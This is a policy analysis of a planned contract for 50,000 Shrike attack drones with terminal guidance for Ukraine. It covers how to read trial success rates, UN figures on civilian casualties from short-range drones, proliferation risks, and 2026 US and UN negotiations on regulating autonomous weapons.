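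Retesting can be less elaborate than a full legal review. The Department of Defense requires testers to check that a change has not weakened critical safety features and to identify any new way the weapon can operate. They should use automated tools and simulation where feasible. New tests may also be necessary when the surroundings change, even if the software stays the same. A Shrike that passed its trials in open fields in summer could perform differently in a snow-covered town.

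The directive also calls for weapons that developers can reprogram quickly. Quick updates let engineers fix a dangerous fault within days but also make it easier to send untested software to the front. In April 2026 the ICRC brought lawyers, soldiers and engineers to Kyiv to discuss how to keep reviews effective when weapons change continuously, according to HLS PILAC's *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development* (2026).

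A contract could list the software changes that require a new test, such as any change to how the software follows, loses or regains a target. The army would also need a record of which version each drone carries, because units could easily have several versions in use at once with 50,000 drones leaving the factory over months.

### How to read a success rate

Suppose a company announces that its guidance succeeds 80% of the time. The figure comes from 100 completed lock-ons, meaning attacks in which a pilot marked a target and the software then flew the drone until the attack ended. The drone hit something in 80 of them. But the unit had launched 200 drones, and the other 100 never completed a lock-on because they crashed, lost their link too early or found no target. The success rate per drone launched is 40%.

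Both figures can be accurate. The 80% is more useful to an engineer assessing how well the software steers, but a commander planning an attack needs the 40%, which means launching two or three drones for each expected hit.

Neither figure shows how many hits were on the wrong target. Suppose 6 of the 80 drones hit a different vehicle from the one the pilot marked, and only 30 of the remaining 74 destroyed their target. The same trial then gives four different results.

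| What is counted | Invented result | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hits per completed lock-on | 80 of 100 | 80% |
| Hits per drone launched | 80 of 200 | 40% |
| Hits on the marked target per drone launched | 74 of 200 | 37% |
| Marked targets destroyed per drone launched | 30 of 200 | 15% |

The six wrong targets lower the hit rate only from 40% to 37%, but they are the most important result of the trial for the people in those vehicles. A buyer should therefore ask for the number of wrong targets as a separate figure.

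Attacks with an unknown outcome can also distort the rate. Suppose the video failed in another 25 lock-ons and nobody saw how they ended. If the company leaves them out, it can still report 80%, but the true figure could be anything from 64%, if all 25 missed, to 84%, if all 25 hit. These attacks probably took place under the heaviest jamming, where the buyer most needs to know how the guidance performs.

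Small trials are especially bad at detecting rare errors. If 100 lock-ons produce no wrong targets, the real error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at a 95% confidence level. If half of the 50,000 Shrikes reached lock-on, a 3% error rate would mean about 750 strikes on the wrong target. To lower the upper limit to 0.1%, testers would need around 3,000 lock-ons with no wrong targets. They could do much of this testing without destroying drones, by using simulation and flights without explosives.

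CSIS estimates that guidance raises success rates to around 70–80%. This is probably the share of launched drones that succeed, because it roughly matches the study's figure of one or two drones per target. The estimate does not include how often drones hit the wrong target. The comparison with unguided drones may also be skewed if units gave the guided ones to their best pilots or used them on easier targets.

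### What would convince an outsider

An outsider would need a record of every drone launched in a trial, including those that crashed or disappeared, with each flight's software version and general conditions. The record should count wrong targets, lost targets and unknown outcomes separately. The trial should include moving vehicles, similar vehicles close together and deliberate attempts to deceive the software, because following a lone tank across an empty field is the easiest test. Testers should also record what the drone does after it loses its target while it has no link to the pilot.

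It matters who runs the trial, because Auterion and SkyFall both have a drone to sell and an army that urgently needs drones has reason to be lenient. The results would be most convincing if neither company paid the testers, the drones were picked at random from normal production, and the test plan was fixed in advance. Flying Shrikes with and without the guidance software, along with cable drones, on the same course would show how much the software adds.

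Ukraine has a fair reason not to publish all of this, since Russia could learn from detailed results where the guidance fails. But it could let independent testers or donor governments see the full data and publish only the overall rates and the conclusion of the legal review. The ministry already published one such conclusion in 2024, when it announced that its forces could use three types of explosive device, the PVP-50, PVP-100 and PVP-200, as long as soldiers set them off by remote control and nobody could fit them with a detonator triggered by the victim. A similar statement about the Shrike could set out the conditions for its use without revealing how the software works.

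## The danger to civilians and the spread of the technology

Small drones have become one of the main dangers to civilians near the front. In *Deadly Drones* (2025), the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine found that short-range drones killed at least 395 civilians and injured 2,635 between 24 February 2022 and 30 April 2025. Russian attacks on Ukrainian-held territory caused 89% of these casualties. More than half occurred in Kherson region, where the Dnipro river separates the two armies.

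The mission's term "short-range drones" also covers drones that drop munitions and return, but most of the attacks that harmed civilians involved FPV drones, the same type as the Shrike.

### The toll in 2026

Civilian casualties from short-range drones have risen steeply since that bulletin. In the first half of 2026, these drones killed 418 civilians and injured 2,437, according to UN data that Dengi.ua's *Drone and Missile Attacks* (2026) took from Reuters. That is more deaths than the mission had verified for the first 38 months of the full-scale war.

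June was the worst month for civilians up to then, according to the monthly update from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). Meduza's *437 civilians dead, 2,610 hurt* (2026) reported that July was worse. The October figures come from the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026).

| Month of 2026 | Killed by short-range drones | Injured | Source |
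|---|---|---|---|
| February | 52 | 222 | OHCHR |
| May | 64 | 539 | OHCHR |
| June | 89 | 588 | OHCHR |
| July | 111 | 710 | Meduza |
| October | 68 | 380 | UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine |

Civilian casualties from short-range drones fell after July, and the decline had already begun by September, when the drones killed or injured 562 civilians, according to EconoTimes' *UN Says Ukraine Civilian Casualties Rose 85% in September* (2026). Casualties in Kherson region dropped in October, and the mission thinks a temporary local ceasefire may be part of the reason. The season may matter too, because in earlier years civilian casualties climbed through the spring and summer. The decline probably doesn't mean that pilots have become more careful.

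Across Ukraine as a whole, long-range missiles and drones harm more civilians than short-range drones do. In October, long-range weapons caused 55% of civilian casualties, mostly by hitting cities beyond a Shrike's range, while short-range drones caused 19%.

### How the UN counts casualties and what it misses

The mission's staff interview victims, relatives and witnesses, then compare the accounts with medical and forensic records, videos and official documents. According to OHCHR's *Ukraine* (2022), they count a casualty only if the verified information would give an ordinarily prudent person reasonable grounds to believe it happened as described. For the 2025 bulletin, they also visited places such as Kherson city and worked out where more than 100 Russian drone videos were filmed.

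Some cases take weeks to confirm, so the totals tend to grow. The mission first counted 274 civilians killed by all weapons in May 2026 and had raised that to 282 by mid-July. October's figures may well rise too.

The count is weakest in Russian-held territory, where the mission has no access. For October, the mission verified 30 civilian casualties there from all weapons, while Russian officials' statements about individual incidents add up to 396 people killed or injured. It could not check most of those claims. Public information from occupied areas is also becoming scarcer, according to Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026).

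Because access is poor, the UN figures probably understate the share of casualties in occupied territory, but this is unlikely to explain the whole imbalance. Even if every Russian claim for October were true, occupied territory would account for only about 15% of the month's civilian casualties in Ukraine.

The gap in the evidence about Ukrainian drone attacks still matters for this contract, because Ukrainian soldiers will fly the Shrikes. Up to April 2025 the mission verified 61 civilians killed and 282 injured by short-range drones in occupied territory. The cars and buses hit in the attacks it reviewed there showed no sign of military use. The mission had no footage from Ukrainian drones to examine, because nobody had made any public. The Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025), a separate UN body, investigated Russian allegations that Ukrainian drones had attacked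 civilians in occupied areas. It could not finish the investigation because it had no access, feared for the safety of witnesses and got no answers from Russia.

### Pilots who could see their victims

On 8 October 2024 a 68-year-old man was returning with his wife from buying vegetables in Antonivka, in Kherson region, when he noticed a drone following their car. He stopped, got out and pulled at his grey hair to show that he was old. Then he raised his hands to show that he was unarmed. The drone's operator dropped a munition on him, injuring him.

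*Deadly Drones* describes Russian footage of drones following buses along their regular routes and dropping munitions through the roof ventilation window. Other drones struck people feeding their dogs, fishing or waiting for a bus. The commission of inquiry concluded that the live cameras left "no doubt about the knowledge and intent of the perpetrators". It found that Russian units under a centralised command had attacked civilians along more than 300 km of the Dnipro as part of a policy to drive them out. It classed the attacks as crimes against humanity.

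The drone pilots over Kherson could recognise civilians and attacked them anyway, which suggests that a human decision does not by itself protect them. A person choosing the target is a safeguard only if they can recognise civilians, want to spare them and have orders that allow it.

Carelessness probably explains some of the other cases. About two-thirds of the civilians killed or injured by short-range drones were men, compared with 50–55% for other weapons in Kherson region. The mission suspects that some operators assume any man near the front is a soldier. Better cameras and software that follows whatever the pilot has marked do not correct that assumption.

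A defender of human control could rightly object that all this is evidence about Russian commanders. Autonomous drones would not have spared the people of Kherson, because the same commanders would have chosen the targets. Unlike software, pilots can also refuse an order, and their choices leave evidence of intent. The commission identified several drone units, their operators and their commanders.

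But these advantages mostly help to establish who is to blame. Even if Auterion or SkyFall assures a buyer that a pilot selects every target, the buyer still needs to know what orders the pilots have and what happens to a pilot who attacks a civilian. The mission recommends training operators in the laws of war, reviewing strikes afterwards and changing tactics based on the results. A government paying for the drones could make all of this a condition of its funding.

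### How onboard guidance could change the harm

The UN figures do not measure the effect of terminal guidance on casualties, because the mission sorts casualties by type of weapon and does not separate drones with guidance from those without. Guidance could raise or lower casualties, depending partly on how many drones an army flies.

Suppose pilots mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one on 2% of flights, and that 20% of drones hit their targets without guidance and 80% with it, which is at the optimistic end of the CSIS estimates.

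| Invented example | 1,000 drones without guidance | 1,000 drones with guidance | 250 drones with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones that hit the chosen target | 200 | 800 | 200 |
| Hits on civilian vehicles chosen by mistake | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Drones that miss | 800 | 200 | 50 |

If guidance quadruples the hit rate, an army that keeps flying 1,000 drones hits four times as many military vehicles and also four times as many civilian ones. If it flies only enough drones to get the same 200 hits as before, it harms no more civilians by mistake, and far fewer of its drones crash with a live charge. Ukrainian brigades get far fewer drones than they say they need, so they would probably fly all of them. The number of civilians hit by mistake could therefore rise even if each strike were no more dangerous than before.

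Fewer misses would still benefit civilians. In May 2025 the mission documented two cases in which the explosive remains of drones went off as people inspected or tried to remove them from their property. One man died, and a father and daughter were injured.

The example leaves out two things that could change the result. Software sometimes switches to the wrong vehicle, which would add to the civilian hits. Guidance may also change how often pilots misjudge a target. They might choose more carefully if they no longer have to steer by a failing picture in the last seconds, but locking on early gives them a poorer view.

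The effect on civilians is much easier to predict when the attacker wants to hit them. Jamming protects an ambulance or a bus as well as it protects a tank, and guidance that works despite jamming would remove that protection. If the Russian units across the river from Kherson had reliable terminal guidance, more of their attacks on cars would presumably succeed. Where the technology spreads next is therefore important, because software that could spare some civilians when a careful army uses it could kill more of them when another army does.

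### How the technology could spread

The mission says short-range drones have spread rapidly on both sides because they are accurate and cheap. No army can guard millions of small drones as closely as it guards expensive missiles. The 50,000 Shrikes will pass through factories, depots and many units, and if one in a thousand went missing, that would be 50 guided drones.

Much of the underlying software is already free for anyone to use, because Auterion built its business on an open-source autopilot. No contract or export licence can withdraw it. But Auterion sells the terminal guidance and can choose its customers. That guidance may also be the part that an armed group lacks most, because it partly replaces the skill of an experienced pilot.

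Capture is harder to prevent. A woman in Dniprovske, in Mykolaiv region, told the commission of inquiry that drones had struck her house three times, and that the second had not exploded and was later removed. Some Shrikes will also fail to explode on the Russian side of the front, with the guidance computer still on board. It is unclear how well Auterion has protected the software against copying. Russian engineers might also learn from a captured drone what makes the guidance lose its target, which would end Ukraine's advantage sooner.

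Russia has the factories to mass-produce copies, but an armed group or criminal gang probably does not and would be more likely to buy or steal finished drones. In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC warned that states and armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse autonomous weapons that target people. It also warned that criminals and terrorists could use such weapons, and that police forces could use them in ways that violate human rights law.

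The ICRC's warning is about weapons that independently select people as targets, but anyone who obtains a drone that only follows marked targets could try to modify it to search for its own. Some drones may already choose their own targets. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* (2026) reported such an attack in Zaporizhzhia.

This contract alone adds little to the number of drones in the world, and refusing it would do little to stop the technology from spreading, since Ukraine buys similar guidance from many other developers. The contract may have a larger effect later, because a production line in Germany and a cheaper, better-tested product would both outlast the order. When the war ends, manufacturers able to build millions of drones a year will want new customers. Governments could limit the spread now by forbidding resale without their consent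 and requiring a record of where each drone went. These records would show which unit or depot was losing drones, though they would not bring stolen ones back.

### Ukraine's case for buying it

Any judgement of these risks has to include why Ukraine wants the drones. Russia invaded it in 2022 with a larger army, and the UN Charter recognises a state's right to defend itself against armed attack. On 2 March 2022 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution titled "Aggression against Ukraine", and two weeks later the International Court of Justice ordered Russia to suspend its military operations. The monitoring mission cites both in the recommendations of *Deadly Drones* and again calls on Russia to stop using force and withdraw.

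Ukraine cannot field as many soldiers as Russia, so it needs each one to do more. If guidance lets a tired or barely trained pilot stop an armoured vehicle with two drones instead of eight, fewer Ukrainians have to hold trenches. It would be hard to ask Ukraine to give up such a weapon because somebody else might misuse it later, particularly when it can't count on Russia to give it up too.

There is also a humanitarian argument for the contract. Short-range drones can now reach about 30 km beyond the front, up from about 10 km, and the zone they threaten moves with the front line. If Russian forces advance 10 km towards a city, thousands more people may come within range. The commission of inquiry found that Russian authorities had deported or forcibly transferred civilians from occupied parts of Zaporizhzhia region. A weapon that helps to stop an advance can protect people from both dangers,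 although casualty counts would not include the people it protected.

The strength of this argument depends on how well the guidance works, which has not been proven on the Shrike. The right of self-defence also doesn't loosen the rules on what a pilot may attack.

Ukraine has its own reason to be strict about those rules, since many of the civilians a Shrike could endanger are Ukrainians living under occupation. In December 2024, a drone dropped a munition on a public bus in Russian-held Horlivka and injured four people, all of them older than 60.

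Choosing a target is often difficult because soldiers on both sides have travelled in ordinary cars. The mission found this in footage and interviews from Kherson region, and also found that Russian soldiers had worn civilian clothes. A Ukrainian pilot looking at a plain car in an occupied village may be unable to tell who is inside. Ukraine could order its pilots not to lock on to such a car unless they have seen soldiers or weapons in it, or have other solid information. This rule would mean losing some genuine targets, but Ukraine could still use the guidance against armoured vehicles, guns and military lorries, for which the case for self-defence is strongest.

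## What governments have agreed and refused to regulate

When Auterion and SkyFall announced their contract in August 2026, the Pentagon was rewriting its policy on autonomous weapons, and the UN expert group was about to finish three years of work towards a possible treaty. By early December neither effort had produced a public rule that would change the contract.

### The American directive under revision

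On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline of 3 September and required the Pentagon to review the policy every year after that.

The order leaves most of the new text's content to the Pentagon, but the text has to fit the memorandum's general policy on military AI. Trump wants officials to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but he also wants every AI system they adopt to be reliable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and correct it when necessary. Nobody can monitor or correct a drone that has lost its radio link. Taken literally, the definition would count against all terminal guidance of this kind, although Pentagon lawyers could answer that American forces have used homing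 weapons for decades and that Trump plainly did not mean to ban them.

Trump also told agencies to make sure, by contract if necessary, that no company can disable or materially change an AI system American forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. This does not protect Ukrainian forces. A supplier that can update the guidance on tens of thousands of drones may also be able to switch it off, so Ukraine could ask for the same clause.

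Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and a former Marine, objected to the 90-day deadline a week after Trump set it. Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that a country where this happened might close its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy would therefore have a reason to cause such an accident by deceiving a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly. Gallego asked six questions, including how the Pentagon would protect civilians in countries that host its forces. He wanted answers by 26 June, but it is unclear whether he got them.

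He warned about haste in his letter, but he wrote it before there was a new text to read, so it isn't evidence that the Pentagon has cut any safeguard. A careful revision could improve the policy. Just Security argued in July that the directive needs tighter definitions but no overhaul, because it is unclear whether its categories can handle different kinds of target groups or new uses of AI. One example is a drone that loses its marked lorry and switches to another.

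The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, three months after the deadline. The revision may be late, or the Pentagon may not have released it. Even under the old directive, the Pentagon said little about how it applied the rules to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

The Autonomous Warfare Command, which will use these weapons, is moving faster. Hegseth announced it on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

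The revision matters to the Shrike contract only if the Pentagon is the buyer. Easier approval of autonomous weapons would not help a drone that follows marked targets, because such a drone is already exempt from senior approval. Weaker testing rules would affect it, since semi-autonomous weapons must still pass realistic tests.

### What the Senate committee proposed

Congress could take some of these decisions away from the Pentagon. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would put the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If the bill passes, a defence secretary could no longer change that process by rewriting the directive.

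The draft requires personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The phrase comes from the directive, which never clearly defined it, so the committee listed requirements for weapons. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and they must receive enough data to monitor it. The weapon must also record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

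A Shrike could not meet several of these requirements after losing its link. If Congress applied them to lock-on weapons throughout the flight, the Pentagon could not buy drones that finish an attack without a link, which is the ability that makes terminal guidance useful. The senators probably do not intend this, because the same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. A more sensible reading is that operators must have these powers for as long as they have a link. The record of target selection is easier to provide for a lock-on drone than for most weapons, since the pilot's ground equipment can store it.

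The committee also wants a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the Pentagon shared it, the record would help anyone buying guidance that has already been used elsewhere. The Pentagon's operational test office would do the testing, but the Pentagon's own budget request for the year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, which would weaken a legal duty to test thoroughly.

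The committee's Republican majority accepted the draft, which is based on a Democratic bill. It is unclear whether the wording survived the later legislative stages. Even if it did, it would apply to the Pentagon's weapons and not to a Ukrainian purchase.

### What the UN experts dropped in September

Since 2023, the UN experts had avoided the question of whether their work should lead to a binding treaty. The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had left this open by asking them for the elements of "an instrument", so governments that wanted a treaty and those that opposed one could work on the same text.

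Support for negotiations grew in the meantime. According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), 42 states said in September 2025 that they were ready to begin negotiating, and a General Assembly resolution that year urged members of the convention to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiation".

The experts finished on 4 September 2026, but the treaty's supporters gave up a good deal to reach agreement. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records the debate that followed in an automatic transcript. Brazil and Ireland regretted that the report no longer required these weapons to be reliable and predictable, or their use to be traceable. Ireland also regretted the loss of a requirement to review weapons again after modification. Norway noted the loss of a rule that a human must authorise material changes to a weapon's mission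 and targets. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

The report still affirms that the laws of war apply, that complying with them requires control and human judgment, and that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. These principles are useful, but hardly any government disputed them. The missing requirements were more specific and would have been more useful for judging a weapon that depends on software. A traceability rule could help investigators establish whether a person or the software chose a target, and a rule on modified weapons would apply to software updates.

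The American delegate explained the gaps differently. The delegate told the meeting that the group had needed more time to agree on when and how states should review modified weapons, and that a future group should take that up. This is plausible because the subject is technical and lawyers also disagree about it, but the experts had already spent 30 days in formal meetings over three years.

None of this would have changed the contract directly. The report is not binding, and all its requirements concern autonomous weapons, so a Shrike that only follows marked vehicles would probably have fallen outside even the stronger draft.

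### The November conference

The members met in Geneva on 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' report. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted treaty negotiations to begin before the end of the year. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed starting them, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

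Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. A dispute over observers' rights disrupted the opening, as Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026), and delegates continued in informal meetings to get round the Russian veto. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the proposal then shrank. His newsletter belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his judgements are partisan, but his account of the changing text is the most detailed.

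Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. By Thursday evening, the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed. On Friday afternoon, the term "framework protocol" appeared on the screen, but few delegates seemed to know what it meant.

The supporters of a treaty made their largest concessions during the night. They first accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions, on the presumption that it would be a protocol, and then dropped that presumption. At about 2 a.m. the text was an offer to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been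 removed.

The conference ended early on 21 November. Its members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, which could be binding or optional, and a group of experts will report back in 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement but conceded that it could be viewed positively or negatively.

Delegates will argue over much the same paragraphs whether their mandate is to "negotiate" or "elaborate," but a mandate to negotiate a protocol would have settled that the result should be law. Under the new mandate to "elaborate," opponents can spend two years on the text and then refuse to make it binding.

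Even the seven countries' plan would probably have come too late for these drones. A treaty negotiated within a year would have been ready in late 2027, and governments would still have had to ratify it. Ukraine uses FPV drones so quickly that it may well have flown all 50,000 by then. The treaty could have affected later orders, including Shrikes from the planned German factory, but only in countries that joined it and only if the drones could select their own targets.

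Campaigners are already looking for a way to avoid the veto. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had pointed to a procedural option in case consensus failed, and Panama had suggested exploring Article 8 of the convention. That article lets a majority of members, currently 65 of 128, call a conference on a new protocol. South Africa, which also wants a treaty, warned in September against moving the subject outside the convention because competing forums could deepen divisions.

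### Where the main governments stand

The second column of the table comes from the September transcript. The third relies on press reports of the November conference, where the decisive talks took place in private.

| Country | Its own statement in September | Its reported position in November |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | existing law is enough, and each state should choose its own form of human control | rejected the word "negotiate" |
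| United States | several more years of expert work, with voluntary exchanges between states | asked for five more years of talks on optional guidelines |
| Ukraine | did not speak in this debate | supported a new protocol or was willing to accept one |
| Germany | a new mandate to work on a "meaningful instrument" | preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol |
| Austria | a mandate to negotiate a protocol | one of the seven sponsors |

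Russia's delegate said in September that he saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions on autonomous weapons, which he said had advantages under the laws of war. He also promised that Russia would work constructively on a new mandate. Diplomats told the Guardian that in November Russia instead deliberately used up time, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the newspaper's report, *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The summary contains no Russian reply.

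Accounts differ on how much the United States is to blame. Løvold writes that both the United States and Russia gradually weakened the text and got what they wanted. The diplomats in the Guardian's report, however, thought the Americans had been looking for wording that everyone could accept. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites an NPR report that the United States proposed five more years of talks. That proposal supports Løvold's account of what Washington wanted, but not of its tactics. Washington did not want a binding treaty soon, but it was Russia that refused the final compromises.

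Ukraine's position is the most relevant to this contract and the hardest to establish. The only evidence for what it wanted in November is Bot Mutiny's summary of a Guardian report, which lists Ukraine among European and NATO states that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol. A year earlier, Ukraine was not among the 44 states listed in the United Nations' *Working paper* (2025), which carried the statement of readiness to negotiate.

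Ukraine could support a protocol and still buy the Shrikes. If they only follow targets that a pilot has marked, a treaty on autonomous weapons would restrict Ukraine little and might restrain Russia. It would restrict Ukraine more if Ukrainian drones already search for targets, or if Ukraine expects to need drones that do. Ukraine might also hesitate to accept limits that Russia refused, because they would then bind only its own army.

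Germany could have more practical influence on the Shrike than the treaty talks, because it would license exports from the planned factory. It was among the 44 states ready to negotiate in 2025, but in November it reportedly favoured an instrument that was not a binding protocol. The two positions are compatible, since a state can be ready to negotiate a non-binding instrument. They suggest that Germany won't press for strict international limits on a product it hopes to manufacture.

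The supporters mainly argued in September that another round of discussion would be pointless. Austria's delegate said that another mandate to deliberate would not resolve any of the open issues, and the ICRC's representative said that the expert group's mandate was finished. Singapore replied that it shared the hope for binding rules, but that a premature treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building these weapons stayed out.

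### The Red Cross's two additions

The ICRC wanted any future treaty to go beyond the experts' draft. In its August 2026 working paper, it proposed two new paragraphs, but the experts' final report contains neither.

The first would ban developing and using autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". It would also ban weapons whose target profile represents people. The wording resembles that of the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which a weapon could select people by itself without a serious risk of attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

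The second addition would allow autonomous weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, and not vehicles that are military only while soldiers are using them. Earlier UN drafts, including the December 2025 draft, contained this limit, but the experts' chair had removed it by July.

Neither addition would stop a pilot from locking a Shrike on to a soldier or a van, because both apply only to weapons that select their own targets. Existing law would still govern the pilot's choice. If the software could search for targets, the additions would ban a Shrike that looked for soldiers and prohibit using one to look for pickup trucks, but they would still allow one that looked for tanks.

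The paragraph banning the targeting of people covers development and design, so Auterion could not install software that searches for people, even if it left the function switched off. The paragraph limiting targets to military objectives covers only use, so a supplier could deliver a drone able to recognise civilian types of vehicle, but the army would have to keep that mode disabled.

Software that recovers a lost target could also fall under the ban. If a pilot marks a soldier who then runs behind a wall, the drone might be designed to attack the next person who comes out. That could be someone the pilot never chose, attacked only because the drone detected a person, which the ICRC's wording seems to forbid.

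The limits would exclude many of an army's most common targets, because soldiers near the front often move on foot or in ordinary vehicles. A searching drone that may attack only tanks and guns would be much less useful to either side. Pilots could still attack the excluded targets by marking them one at a time, however. The army would lose only the ability to attack people and vans where jamming prevents a pilot from seeing them, and mistakes are most likely in those attacks.

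### Whether existing law is enough

Russia's delegate argued that international humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI. Several other governments argued similarly in November, according to Bot Mutiny. The argument is fairly convincing for a lock-on drone, because a pilot chooses the target and a court can ask whether that choice was reasonable.

New rules would also do little about deliberate crimes. Russian drone units attacked civilians in Kherson who were clearly protected under existing rules, and a commander who ignores those rules would ignore a new protocol too. India's delegate warned that rules need to keep pace with technology and should not stigmatise it. A treaty that takes years to negotiate could easily describe weapons that armies no longer buy.

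Opponents argue that general rules leave too much open. Austria wants to prevent a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations", and American policy is an example of how this can happen. Its central phrase about human judgment had no clear definition for years, and now Congress and the Pentagon may each define it differently. In September the ICRC's representative complained that the experts' report had restated general principles without giving developers and users the specific guidance they need.

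The complaint is well founded. The laws of war mostly ask what an attacker should have known and done in a particular attack. They give very little guidance to an engineer writing tracking software, who has to decide months before the attack what the drone should do when it loses track of a lorry and how often it may pick the wrong one.

A specific ban is also easier to enforce than a general duty. It is hard to prove that a particular attack was unlawful when much of the evidence is destroyed with the drone. If the ban the ICRC proposes on targeting people were law, recovering a drone with software built to search for people could be enough to show a violation.

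The point about Kherson applies to war criminals, but most users of such a treaty would be other people, including army lawyers, engineers, donor governments and officials who license exports. If the Shrike only follows marked targets, existing law is enough for them, because the buyer can write the missing requirements on testing, records and updates into the contract. If it can search for targets by itself, they would have to decide without agreed rules whether it may look for people or only for tanks, and Ukraine and Germany might well decide differently about the same drone.
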